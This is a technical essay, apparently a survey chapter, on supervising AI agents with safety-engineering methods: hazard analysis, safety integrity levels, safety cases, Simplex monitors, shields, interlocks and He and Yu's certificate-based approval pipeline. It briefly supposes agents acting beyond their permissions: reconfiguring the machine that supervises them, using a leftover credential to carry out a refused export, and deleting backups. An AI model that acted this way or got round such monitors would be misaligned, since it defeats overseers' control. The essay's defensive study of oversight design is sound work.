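System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding the conditions that matter. As Leveson and Thomas describe it, the engineer first identifies losses, which are outcomes that the people affected will not accept. For the water tank, these might be flood damage and a town without water. The engineer then draws a boundary around the parts the designers have some control over. The agent, sensor, valve and staff are inside it, and the town's demand for water is outside.

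Bloomfield and Rushby warn that drawing this boundary too tightly is a cause of failure, especially when engineers consider only the equipment or the algorithm. They cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that caused a worldwide outage. For the tank, the boundary should therefore include the process that delivers updates to the agent.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The tank's two obvious hazards are the water rising above a safe maximum and the water falling below a safe minimum. A sensor failure is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, and an engineer who starts from causes can easily overlook some. The engineer then restates each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "the water must stay below the maximum". A further constraint is that if the water does pass the maximum, something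 must detect this and stop the inflow before the tank overflows.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Next, the engineer draws the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information comes back. At the tank, a shift operator supervises the agent, the agent sets the valve, and the sensor reports the water level to both the operator and the agent. Every controller, human or automatic, has a process model, which is its picture of what it controls. If the agent's process model shows the tank half full when it is nearly full, the agent will choose a bad setting even if its reasoning is otherwise sound.

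The engineer then looks for situations in which each command would create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action and say there can be no others. The table applies these types to the tank.

| Type | Example at the tank | Hazard | What a check on proposals can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not reduce the inflow when the tank is nearly full and demand is low | Too high | Nothing, because there is no proposal |
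| Given | The agent increases the inflow when the tank is nearly full | Too high | Refuse it |
| Wrongly timed | The agent reduces the inflow when it is too late for the valve to close | Too high | Approve it, without preventing the overflow |
| Wrong duration | The agent leaves the valve almost shut after the morning demand begins | Too low | Nothing, because the setting was safe when the agent proposed it |

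Each example describes the real state of the tank, not the agent's belief about it. The reasons for a mistaken belief come later in the analysis.

An omitted action can be as dangerous as a wrong one, but a check that runs only when the agent proposes an action cannot detect the omission. On a cloud platform, for example, the agent repairing the degraded service might rotate the database credentials and then fail to pass the new ones to the services that log in. The database would then be unreachable to those services, even though the approved step was correct.

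A defender of action certification could answer that the checker should require a proposal every five minutes, even if the proposal is to leave the valve alone, and raise an alarm when none arrives. This would help a good deal at the tank, but someone must first do a hazard analysis to establish that a lack of proposals is dangerous and how long it can safely last. The alarm also helps only if a person or a device can then move the valve.

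*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents that use tools, with rules that can require an action as well as forbid one. In its example, an agent that resolves calendar clashes moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment, then emails coworkers and reveals what the appointment is for. Doshi et al. start from the losses that users and coworkers would suffer and derive two requirements, that emails leave out private details and that every participant hear about a change. A "blocklist" enforces the first by stopping private data from flowing into emails, and a "mustlist" enforces the second by requiring an email to each participant after every change. Other rules allow safe actions without confirmation or require the agent to ask the user about doubtful ones.

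Doshi and colleagues tested the design in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but none when they were in place, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The test covered only a model of the agent, because they had not yet built the engine that would enforce the rules. A mustlist suits duties triggered by the agent's own calls, but at the tank the water level triggers the duty to reduce the inflow, so software outside the agent has to watch the level.

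Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with a specific task, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that may do anything. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can run any command its identity permits, and nobody could fill in a table like the one above for every Azure command. To use STPA, an operator would first have to narrow the agent's job or group commands by their effects and analyse each group.

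The four types also apply to whatever approves the agent's actions. At the tank, a validator could approve a setting that causes an overflow, refuse one that would prevent it, or answer too late. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the types in this way to software that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The controllers it examines include the model, the validators, the voting component, the gate that releases results and the engineer on call. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call and a report released with unresolved errors. He and Yu's validator panel has similar parts, so an operator could examine it in the same way.

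To complete the analysis, the engineer asks why each unsafe command might occur and why a safe command might have no effect. The sensor may stick, or its reading may arrive late. The agent may assume that its previous command worked, which Leveson and Thomas call a common flaw, particularly where there is no feedback. Or the valve may jam after the agent sends the right setting. Each scenario leads to a change in the design, such as a second sensor of a different type or a signal that reports the valve's true position.

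Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the others found, and more, at a lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so this evidence comes from an interested party, and the handbook refers to workshop presentations instead of giving the results. A complete list of types does not guarantee a complete analysis, because a person still has to think of the situations. Agents are harder to analyse because, as *RL-STPA* (2026) explains, the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components, but analysts must reinterpret them for a trained neural network. There is also little experience of using STPA on frontier AI systems, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes as recent.

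### How reliable the protection must be

Hazard analysis identifies what to prevent, and engineers must then decide how reliably to prevent it. IEC 61508 is a general industry standard for this, and its current edition is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Ladkin (2008) explains that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the standard to judge whether the makers of a critical system have reduced its risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

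The standard applies to safety functions, such as "close a shut-off valve when the water reaches a set height". Each function gets a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The level depends on how much the function must reduce the risk. Suppose a tank would overflow twice a year without protection, and the water company will tolerate one overflow in a hundred years. The function must then reduce the risk by a factor of 200, so it can fail no more than one in 200 times it is needed. PR electronics, which makes industrial signal equipment, gives 200 as an example of a factor that calls for SIL 2.

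The level applies to the shut-off function, and the agent doesn't need one. But replacing the agent can change the target that function must meet. If a new agent brought the tank to the point of overflowing twenty times a year, the shut-off function would have to reduce that rate by a factor of 2,000 to meet the same tolerance, and the existing equipment might no longer be good enough.

For functions that operate often or continuously, engineers use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, part of a product manual, explains that the limit applies to the entire safety-related system and that engineers add up the values along the chain. If a sensor has a value of 2 × 10⁻⁷, a controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ and a valve 4 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The total is always higher than the value of any single part. Adding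 a language model to the chain would require a figure for the model, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI evaluation lacks theories that could give such confidence in the model's behaviour. This is a strong reason to keep the model out of the safety function.

Meeting a level takes more than a low calculated probability of failure. The equipment maker ABB says engineers must also consider the architecture and how well the development process guards against design errors. According to PR electronics, one of the standard's routes requires a SIL 3 function to survive one hardware fault and a SIL 4 function to survive two. Spare hardware gives little protection against a mistake in a program, since a second copy of the program contains the same mistake.

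Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the most critical systems need different methods of design and justification from everyday ones, and that a company can't meet their targets by doing ordinary development more carefully. For the worst aircraft failures, engineers aim for a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is too low for a person to expect to observe one in a lifetime. Any approver would also face the problem of how much testing such a target demands.

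### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. "Assurance case" is a broader term that also covers properties such as security. The following fragment, with invented figures, is about the tank overflowing.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tank will not overflow, whatever the agent does |
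| Argument | A float switch closes a separate shut-off valve when the tank has room for another 30 m³. The valve closes within 60 seconds, and the pipe delivers at most 0.2 m³ per second, so no more than 12 m³ can enter before it has closed |
| Evidence | Records of monthly closing tests, flow measurements at full pressure, and drawings that show no other inlet |
| Doubt | The agent might be able to change the height at which the switch operates |
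| Answer | A site inspection confirmed that the switch is hard-wired and has no network connection |

A full case would also use failure data to show that the switch and valve meet SIL 2. The fragment does not depend on the agent's judgement. Its argument holds whether the agent sends a wrong setting or none at all, so it covers omissions, which a check on proposals cannot detect.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a recorded doubt a "defeater". In Assurance 2.0, their version of the method, people who write a case must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk, and they keep the refuted ones on file for later reviewers. This is meant to counter complacency and confirmation bias, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider the main dangers in assurance. A case written only to obtain permission can look thorough and still omit an important doubt.

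They also separate what was measured from what is useful to know. "The valve closed within 60 seconds in every monthly test" is a measurement. The useful claim is that it will do so in an emergency, and inferring that from the measurement requires a reason, such as that the tests took place at full pressure. For AI, this inference is usually the weak step. Developers test models at random or have people try to provoke bad behaviour, and Bloomfield and Rushby find that the results give very low confidence about use in the field.

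A safeguard can also create a hazard. If the float switch trips by mistake and the shut-off valve stays closed, the town runs out of water, so the case needs another branch for the low-water hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly note that engineers who add fire-suppression equipment to an aircraft's electronics bay must then consider the failure of that equipment.

The same kind of argument could have protected the restore points in He and Yu's backup case. Suppose the operator keeps recent backups in a separate account, where the agent's identity can't delete anything. The operator can then claim that no deletion by the agent will remove every restorable copy, without having to predict how the agent will read the word "active". The system view is most persuasive here because one permission setting replaces many good judgements. But the argument covers only a harm that somebody foresaw.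 Separate backups don't stop the agent from exporting logs full of personal data, so an operator would have to identify that hazard and make a separate argument about it.

### When the agent changes every week

The main objection is that engineers write a safety case for a particular design, and agents keep changing. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind traditional cases: a fairly stable product, a fairly stable body of evidence, and people in charge of changes. Agents undermine all three. The developer may update the model, or an operator may change the prompt or add a tool. An AI tool may also have selected or summarised the evidence.

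For example, an operator who wrote a safety case for the AWS DevOps Agent in June 2026 could have relied on the agent's inability to change resources. AWS added directed actions in August but left them off by default, so the case would have remained valid until someone at the company switched them on, perhaps without knowing that the case existed.

One reply is to use a dynamic assurance case, which is kept up to date while the system runs. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach a measure of confidence to the claims in a case. Subjective logic divides each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. An engineer can therefore distinguish a claim with strong evidence against it from one with hardly any evidence either way.

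The initial values come from evidence gathered during design. Once the system is running, software tracks safety performance indicators over successive periods. For the tank, an indicator might be how often the water passes a warning mark. A period without violations raises confidence in the related claim. A violation lowers it promptly, because Herd and Heinemann chose a quick response to danger over an exact statistical update. They demonstrated the method in a simulation of a driver-assistance function that detects construction cones, so how well it would work for an agent with many tools is unknown.

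Even where the method works, rising confidence needs careful interpretation. A hundred days without incident provide little evidence about an overflow expected once in a hundred years. If the developer then replaces the model, those days are weak evidence about the new one, and it would be prudent to discard at least some of the confidence they produced.

Other work concentrates on the changes themselves. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes monitors that detect when operation departs from the design's assumptions. It also describes ReASSURE, a method that identifies which parts of an assurance case an update affects, so that engineers can renew that evidence first. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists three obstacles: too much live evidence, the difficulty of revising arguments automatically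 when an AI system's behaviour changes, and a lack of common standards. Bloomfield and Rushby, who took part in a US defence research programme on automating certification, believe that much more automation is feasible but describe some of the tools as immature.

A simpler reply is to rest the argument on parts that change slowly. The fragment about the tank does not mention the model, so the developer can replace the model every week without changing the fragment, provided the new model does not trigger the shut-off valve much more often. But changes to what the agent can reach can invalidate the argument. If a technician connects the float switch to the network for convenience, the answer to the recorded doubt becomes false. *Accountable partial understanding* therefore recommends that cases track what authority people have delegated to the agent and which events would invalidate the argument.

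For the tank, connecting the switch would be such an event, and the case would need to name a person who can remove the agent's control of the valve when it happens. That person would also need a way to run the tank without the agent and enough practice to do it at midnight.

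## How safety-critical engineering supervises an untrusted controller

Engineers in aviation, process plants and railways already check commands while equipment is running. They design the check together with the sensors it relies on and the fallback that takes over when it rejects a command, and they assure all three as one system.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to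 predict the collision, not work out that the pilot was unconscious, so the same method would work with a faulty autopilot at the controls.

Hobbs and colleagues call this run-time assurance. A trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller, which may be a person or a program. The monitor lets the controller's commands through unless they would endanger the system, in which case a backup replaces or changes them. The monitor does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers can replace the controller without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the controller itself.

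### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. A 1998 paper introduced the name, and the computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. An advanced controller normally runs the plant, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A decision module, also verified, checks the advanced controller's commands and switches to the simple controller while recovery is still possible.

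*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that is proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and a checker then tests whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting, so the output is always correct whatever the fast program does.

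A command to a physical plant is harder to check because the correct command may be unknown. Sha's solution is to judge the state the command would lead to, and to allow the command if the simple controller could still take over safely from there. This is an easier test than the one He and Yu give their validators, which must decide whether the evidence justifies a change. Sha's decision module only has to establish that a safe takeover would still be possible, so it can allow a command that is odd or wasteful.

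Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the control laws of the Boeing 747, which engineers had understood for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The decision module therefore has to check more than whether the plant is within its limits now. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit, from recoverable states, where the simple controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can't stop in time. A car whose strongest braking is a can stop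 within a distance d from a speed of at most √(2ad). With braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is only about 7 miles an hour at two feet.

### When the monitor at the tank must act

The same reasoning gives a rule for the water tank. Suppose the tank overflows at 10.0 m and the water can rise by at most 0.5 m a minute. The monitor needs one minute to detect a problem, and the valve needs two minutes to close. The monitor must therefore act when the water reaches

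10.0 − 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 8.5 m

When the water reaches 9.2 m, it may already be too late to prevent an overflow, because the level can rise another metre in two minutes even if the valve starts to close at once. A check that refuses new settings only when the water reaches 10.0 m would therefore act too late.

The sum uses the fastest possible rise instead of the current one because the town can stop drawing water at any moment and the agent can open the valve further before the monitor takes over.

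The monitor may not prevent an overflow if that worst-case rate is set too low. Suppose a contractor fits a larger pump, and the water can now rise by 0.6 m a minute. The monitor still acts at 8.5 m and the valve still closes in two minutes, but the water reaches 8.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 10.3 m, and the tank overflows even though every component worked as designed. The threshold should have been 8.2 m, or lower to leave a margin, which the original design lacked because the water could already rise exactly to the brim.

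Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from it. Engineers can allow for uncertainty by assuming a wider range of behaviour, but this reduces performance. If they assume a rise of 1.0 m a minute, the monitor must act at 7.0 m, and the agent can no longer use the 1.5 m of storage above that level.

For the tank, engineers can work out the threshold in advance. In more complicated plants the boundary may be too hard to calculate, so the monitor simulates the fallback from the current state and checks that the plant would stay within its limits. Hobbs and colleagues say that this adapts more easily when the plant changes, but the simulation can become less accurate the further ahead it runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that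 the way engineers characterise the recoverable states limits which switching rules are safe.

The monitor also has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a plant only from faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash also stops the safety controller or the decision module, the plant loses its protection. *S3A* (2012) describes a version in which both run on hardware separate from the complex controller's. To detect malware, its decision module monitors the state of the computer as well as the plant. This separation matters more when the controller is an agent with administrative access, because the agent might restart or reconfigure the machine that supervises it.

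### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation has a published standard for this approach. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269, comes from the international standards organisation ASTM and is mainly for unmanned aircraft. It applies to any "complex function", meaning a component not developed to accepted aerospace standards, including one based on machine learning.

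Four trusted parts surround the complex function. An input manager checks incoming data, for example by comparing independent measurements. A safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function's output, or both. A switch determines which commands the aircraft receives, and a recovery function provides safe commands when the monitor selects it.

The designer sets two limits. The outer one marks the edge of safe behaviour, like the 10.0 m at the tank. The inner one, like the 8.5 m, is where the monitor switches to the recovery function. The recovery function may then bring the aircraft back inside the inner limit, so that the complex function can resume control, or it may keep the aircraft safe without doing so. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, the run-time assurance has failed. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor's reading to the end of the recovery.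 It also tells them to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent "chattering", which is rapid switching back and forth between the two functions.

The standard's idea of coverage is particularly useful for AI agents. An operating condition is covered only if some monitor can detect misbehaviour there and some recovery function can deal with it. The designer must ensure that the system operates only in covered conditions. If a cloud operator adopted this rule, an agent could use only those operations for which the operator could both detect a mistake and recover from it.

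Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues worked on the revision of the standard and discuss it in *ASTM F3269*. They say the trusted parts must meet the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. Run-time assurance therefore lets engineers apply the same standard of proof to something simpler. This is a serious obstacle to using a language model as the monitor for a critical function, because developers would have to assure the model to a level they could not reach for the agent.

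The appropriate fallback varies. In one example, a learning autopilot has an automatic recovery function, and the pilot can also take over. In another, an experimental cargo aircraft from the German Aerospace Center must stay inside a geofence, a boundary on the map. If the aircraft crosses the boundary, the system terminates the flight to keep it away from populated areas.

### Shields

A shield applies the same principle to rules in a formal language. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers write the safety rules in temporal logic, which can express statements about events over time, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". They also supply a simplified model of how the environment can behave.

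A shield is software that stops a controller, here a learning program, from taking unsafe actions. It is generated by a tool that models safety as a game between the controller and its environment, and computes every state from which the controller can keep to the safety rules whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it leads to one of these states. It can either give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the controller's choice if it is unsafe.

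The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and users draw between 0 and 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The resulting game has 602 states, and the software derives two thresholds from it. The shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nobody draws water. When the tank runs low, the shield holds the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

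The second threshold covers omissions, which a check on proposed actions misses. A shield acts at every time step, so it can open the valve if the tank is emptying and the controller does nothing.

The proof depends on the model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues deliberately count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the shield, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. If 3 litres a second flowed into the tank, which the model rules out, the tank could overflow even though the proof is correct.

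Shields also need a way to choose an action when none is safe enough, because a plant can't wait for someone to find a better option. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool for shields that limit the probability of breaking a rule. When no available action meets the limit, the shield falls back to the least unsafe ones.

### Protection that does not depend on the controller

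Process plants such as refineries also have safety instrumented systems. These consist of sensors, a logic unit, and devices such as shut-off valves, all separate from the equipment that normally controls the plant. The float switch and shut-off valve in the tank's safety case are a simple example. A safety instrumented system checks the state of the plant rather than the controller's commands. When a pressure, temperature or level passes its limit, the logic unit closes the valve or stops the pump, whatever the main controller is doing. The plant normally stays shut down until a person has investigated and reset the system.

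This protection is crude because the system can't distinguish a harmless excursion from a dangerous one, so it stops production for both. It may have to act only once in many years, but it must work when that happens. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a tank's level gauge stuck and the independent high-level switch also failed. Petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded.

Railway interlocking, by contrast, checks commands. When a signaller requests a route for a train, the interlocking checks that the track is clear, that the points (the movable rails at a junction) are in the right position and locked, and that no conflicting route is in use. If any condition fails, the signal stays red. After clearing the signal, the interlocking keeps the points locked and blocks conflicting routes until the train has passed or someone has safely cancelled the route. Engineers first built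 interlockings from mechanical levers, then from electrical relays, and now often use computers.

An interlocking resembles the policy engines that check tool calls, but it checks the state of the whole junction, including every other route in use. It does not check the signaller's reasons, so it will let a signaller send a train to the wrong town if the train can get there without a collision. An interlocking can rely on refusing unsafe requests because a train that obeys a red signal stops, and a stopped train is usually safe.

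### Permits to work

Hazardous plants use a written permit as a similar check on maintenance. Before a fitter takes a pump apart, an authorised person issues a permit that names the job, the equipment, the hazards, the precautions and the period allowed for the work. The precautions often include isolating the equipment by closing valves or cutting the power, and the workers fit padlocks so that nobody can restart it. The work doesn't begin without the permit. When it ends, the workers sign the permit off and hand the equipment back.

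Like an execution contract, a permit covers one job and lists the conditions that must hold. But a permit also relies on arrangements in the plant, such as padlocks and the handover between shifts. These arrangements failed on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988. During routine, authorised maintenance, workers had removed a pump's safety valve and fitted a temporary cover over the opening. Because this information did not reach the night shift, they started the pump, according to the public inquiry. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died.

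### Language models in physical plant

Researchers have begun to use these methods with language models. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested a model on a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixture into two products. Every five minutes the model proposed new purity targets. Conventional controllers carried them out, so the model never operated the equipment directly.

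Before a target takes effect, a gate copies the column's simulated state and runs it forward 30 minutes. It checks the forecast against nine limits on purity, liquid levels and flows. If the forecast breaks a limit or the simulation fails, the gate blocks the target and substitutes the last one it accepted. It also logs which limit the forecast broke and by how much.

In some runs the model settled for a worse purity than required. At one operating point the gate reduced the largest accumulated error from 11.46 to 0.774 but did not eliminate the problem. A one-line change to the model's prompt did, reducing the affected runs from six in ten to none. Improving the agent can therefore be a better fix than an external check, even when the check works.

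Rosenthal also recorded 590 interventions by the gate. Of these, 534 occurred where the required purity was at a safety limit, so even good operation was liable to reach that limit. The number of blocked proposals is therefore a poor measure of how many accidents a gate has prevented. The gate still corrected 318 actively harmful proposals, some of which seem to be among the 534. Rosenthal concludes that engineers must design the targets, the limits and the rule for accepting proposals together.

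The gate had one large advantage in the experiment, because the column was a simulation and the gate made its forecasts with a copy of it. A real column would differ from its model, and the gate would then have the same problem as the tank monitor with the wrong worst-case rate. The gate's forecasts also rely on the flow into the column staying constant during the 30 minutes. Rosenthal found that the agent was much better than a conventional controller at reaching some new targets, but made about ten times the error when it had to hold the column steady against disturbances, and recommends the conventional controller as the default.

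*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent that changes settings on a real air-handling plant, of the kind that keeps industrial rooms extremely dry. Every change goes through a single path, where fixed code checks whether the setting is on the list for that run, whether the value is within range, whether a person has recently changed anything, and whether the change satisfies a further condition. Checking for recent human changes is a simple way to stop an agent from undoing an operator's work. Most of these checks are closer to a policy engine than to Simplex, because lists and ranges don't establish that the plant can recover.

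*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) is closer to Rosenthal's approach. A language model proposes changes to the controller of a machine that processes material passing from one roll to another. Each proposal must first pass a simulation test by staying within the operating limits, avoiding abrupt changes that could damage the motors, and not making control worse.

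In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026), the model writes programs for a small industrial computer that controls a sorting machine. The system has four levels of access, from advice only to deployment, and an engineer must confirm each program before it reaches the machine. The developers had to explain the machine's layout to the model because the list of inputs and outputs did not describe it. A checker given only that list would also lack this information.

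### From a water level to a configuration change

Run-time assurance works for the tank because engineers can measure the water level, put a limit on how fast it rises, and rely on a valve to stop it. Some changes to computing infrastructure share these features. Suppose an agent may spend at most €10,000 on extra machines, the machines cost at most €500 an hour, and it takes three hours to notice the spending and remove the machines. By the same calculation as before, a monitor must act when spending reaches €8,500.

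Most changes fit less well. The table considers the five steps that He and Yu's agent proposed in order to repair a degraded service.

| Proposed change | What a monitor could measure | Warning before harm | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a network rule | Which outside addresses can reach private services | None, since an attacker can connect as soon as the rule takes effect | Remove the rule, which does not undo a break-in |
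| Add machines | Spending and use of quotas | Yes, because both grow at a rate that operators can limit | Remove the machines |
| Rotate the database credentials | Failed logins | Little, since logins can fail at once | Restore the old credentials, if they still work |
| Roll back a release | Known vulnerabilities in the old version | None that predicts an attack | Reinstall the newer release, along with its fault |
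| Export diagnostic logs | Personal data in the file | None, because the leak happens with the export | None |

Only the extra machines build up gradually, much like water in a tank. The others can cause harm in a single step, so they have no margin like the 1.5 m between the monitor's threshold and the overflow.

For the network rule, software can calculate which addresses will be able to reach a database, and an operator can forbid some of them. But whether the firewall change is justified depends on the reasons for it, which no sensor measures. Nor does anyone have a model that predicts how a justified change becomes an unjustified one. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) similarly argues that shields and Simplex enforce a specification over actions in a modelled environment, while an agent's authority to act also depends on matters outside that model, such as whether its information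 is up to date and whether a qualified reviewer is available.

Zabolotnii proposes that an agent may act only if it passes every mandatory check, and that an unknown result counts as a failure. Zabolotnii tested this rule on AI coding agents with 124 cases that another company's model had written blind. The rule let through 35 of the 79 faults in them. Requiring every check to pass did not help when no check responded to the fault. A level sensor detects that a tank is filling up whether the cause is a bad command, a jammed valve or a burst pipe. No single measurement reveals every configuration mistake in this way, so an operator may need a separate detector for each type and will probably miss some.

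Operators can still make some changes easier to supervise. Many already release new software to a few servers first, watch the error rate, and restore the old version if errors increase. As with the tank, this gives them a measurable quantity, limits how fast harm can spread, and keeps a fallback ready. It works for faults that quickly cause errors, but not for a vulnerability that nobody has exploited yet.

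Interlocking may work better than Simplex for changes that happen in one step, because it relies on fixed conditions and doesn't have to predict motion. An operator could refuse any deletion that would remove the last restorable copy of a database, and lock that copy while a restore is in progress. As Bloomfield and Rushby note, conventional software can check the results of some tasks that need AI. But railway track layouts rarely change, and engineers can list every pair of conflicting routes. In a cloud platform, agents and engineers change the layout every day, and the conditions would have to be updated to match.

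Once the log export had sent the data out, even a perfect monitor would have no fallback to switch to. ASTM's coverage rule would bar the agent from such an operation. An operator who wants the agent to perform it anyway has to rely on the quality of the approval given beforehand.

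## The case for combining both

If an agent's export of a log can't be undone, the approval beforehand is the only protection. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, He and Yu argue that approval depends on current policy, accurate evidence and effective enforcement as well as good judgement. Validators might judge an export correctly against a privacy policy that the company replaced last week, or rely on a record that wrongly describes the file as free of personal data. Or they might refuse the export, but the agent could still carry it out with a credential left on its machine.

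The rest of the system depends just as much on the approval step. A policy on personal data has no effect until software applies it to a particular file about to go to a particular address. Wu and colleagues use the term "execution boundary" for the last point at which a system can deny an action. Before that point the agent may still change the action, and after it the action has happened. He and Yu therefore keep the check on each action and use it to test the conditions that system assurance covers.

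The panel in this design comes from Semantic Quorum Assurance, but any panel that returns signed votes could replace it. "Sovereign" means that the operator keeps control of the policies, evidence, signing keys and credentials, even if another company supplies the model. In one of He and Yu's case studies, a cloud operator uses a foreign model to plan repairs. The model can propose exporting diagnostic data, but local software decides whether the data may leave the country and is the only software with the credentials to send it.

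### One firewall change in seven stages

He and Yu trace a firewall change through the whole process. An operations agent trying to end an outage proposes to allow inbound traffic on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

| Stage | What happens to the firewall change | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compile | The request becomes an execution contract: add a rule for port 443 to one named group of firewall rules, and delete that rule to undo the change | A malformed request or an unsupported operation |
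| 2. Bind evidence | Software collects the latency readings, the current settings and the incident ticket, and computes a digest of them | Stale readings or a missing ticket |
| 3. Score | The change scores 8.5, which puts it in level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 | No score |
| 4. Route | The policy engine selects a validator panel plus human signatures | A path weaker than the policy demands |
| 5. Certify | The assurance airlock checks the votes and signatures, then signs a certificate | A veto or a missing human signature |
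| 6. Execute | The broker checks the certificate against current conditions and makes the change | Settings that have changed too much, or an old epoch |
| 7. Record | The ledger stores the outcome together with the certificate | A failed write |

The assurance airlock, which issues the certificates, is unrelated to the proof-checking Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues. If the agent had asked to open port 22, which is used for remote logins, to the whole internet, a security validator would have vetoed the change at the fifth stage. A failure at the seventh stage can't stop the change because the broker has already made it, so the operator has a changed firewall and an incomplete record.

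The digest in the second stage is a short fingerprint of the evidence. Human reviewers sign it together with the contract, as the validators already do in Semantic Quorum Assurance, so an auditor can later establish what evidence they were all given. The signatures don't make the evidence true, because a faulty monitor can send a false but properly signed report of high latency, and the digest will still be valid. He and Yu check the age and origin of evidence, but they acknowledge that signed false evidence from a compromised source remains a risk.

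The score in the third stage uses the same five inputs as the score in Semantic Quorum Assurance, but it is a weighted sum instead of a maximum. He and Yu don't give the scale of the sum, so it is hard to tell how serious a score of 8.5 is. In their proposal, engineers would set the weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with expert opinion, and would favor stricter review when there is little evidence.

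### Four conditions and a certificate

The airlock admits a contract C only if four conditions all hold:

Admit(C) = policy ∧ evidence ∧ assurance ∧ authority

The policy condition requires the rules to permit this kind of action on this resource. The evidence condition requires the necessary evidence to exist, be fresh and come from a trusted source. The assurance condition requires the contract to have completed the review its level calls for. The authority condition requires the broker's identity, the period of validity and the revocation state to be in order. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another, so a panel's unanimous approval can't replace a missing incident ticket.

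The backup case shows why He and Yu's design also needs the panel. The agent had permission to delete files on the volume, so the policy condition could hold. The directory listing was genuine and recent, so the evidence condition could hold too, and the broker's authority was valid. But the agent had misread the word "active". Of the four conditions, only assurance might have caught the mistake, and only if the contract's level required a panel. If someone had forged the listing, a panel that trusted it could have approved the deletion, and checking where the evidence came from would have protected the files better.

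An admitted contract receives a certificate with twelve fields. The contract and the evidence digest identify the change and the grounds for it. The consequence score, the autonomy level and the certification path record how strict the review had to be, and the validators' votes and the human signatures record the review. Four more fields limit the certificate's use: the identity under which the change runs, the validity period, the policy version and the revocation epoch. The last field is the airlock's signature. After the change, the broker signs a separate outcome record with the result, the time and a digest of the new state.

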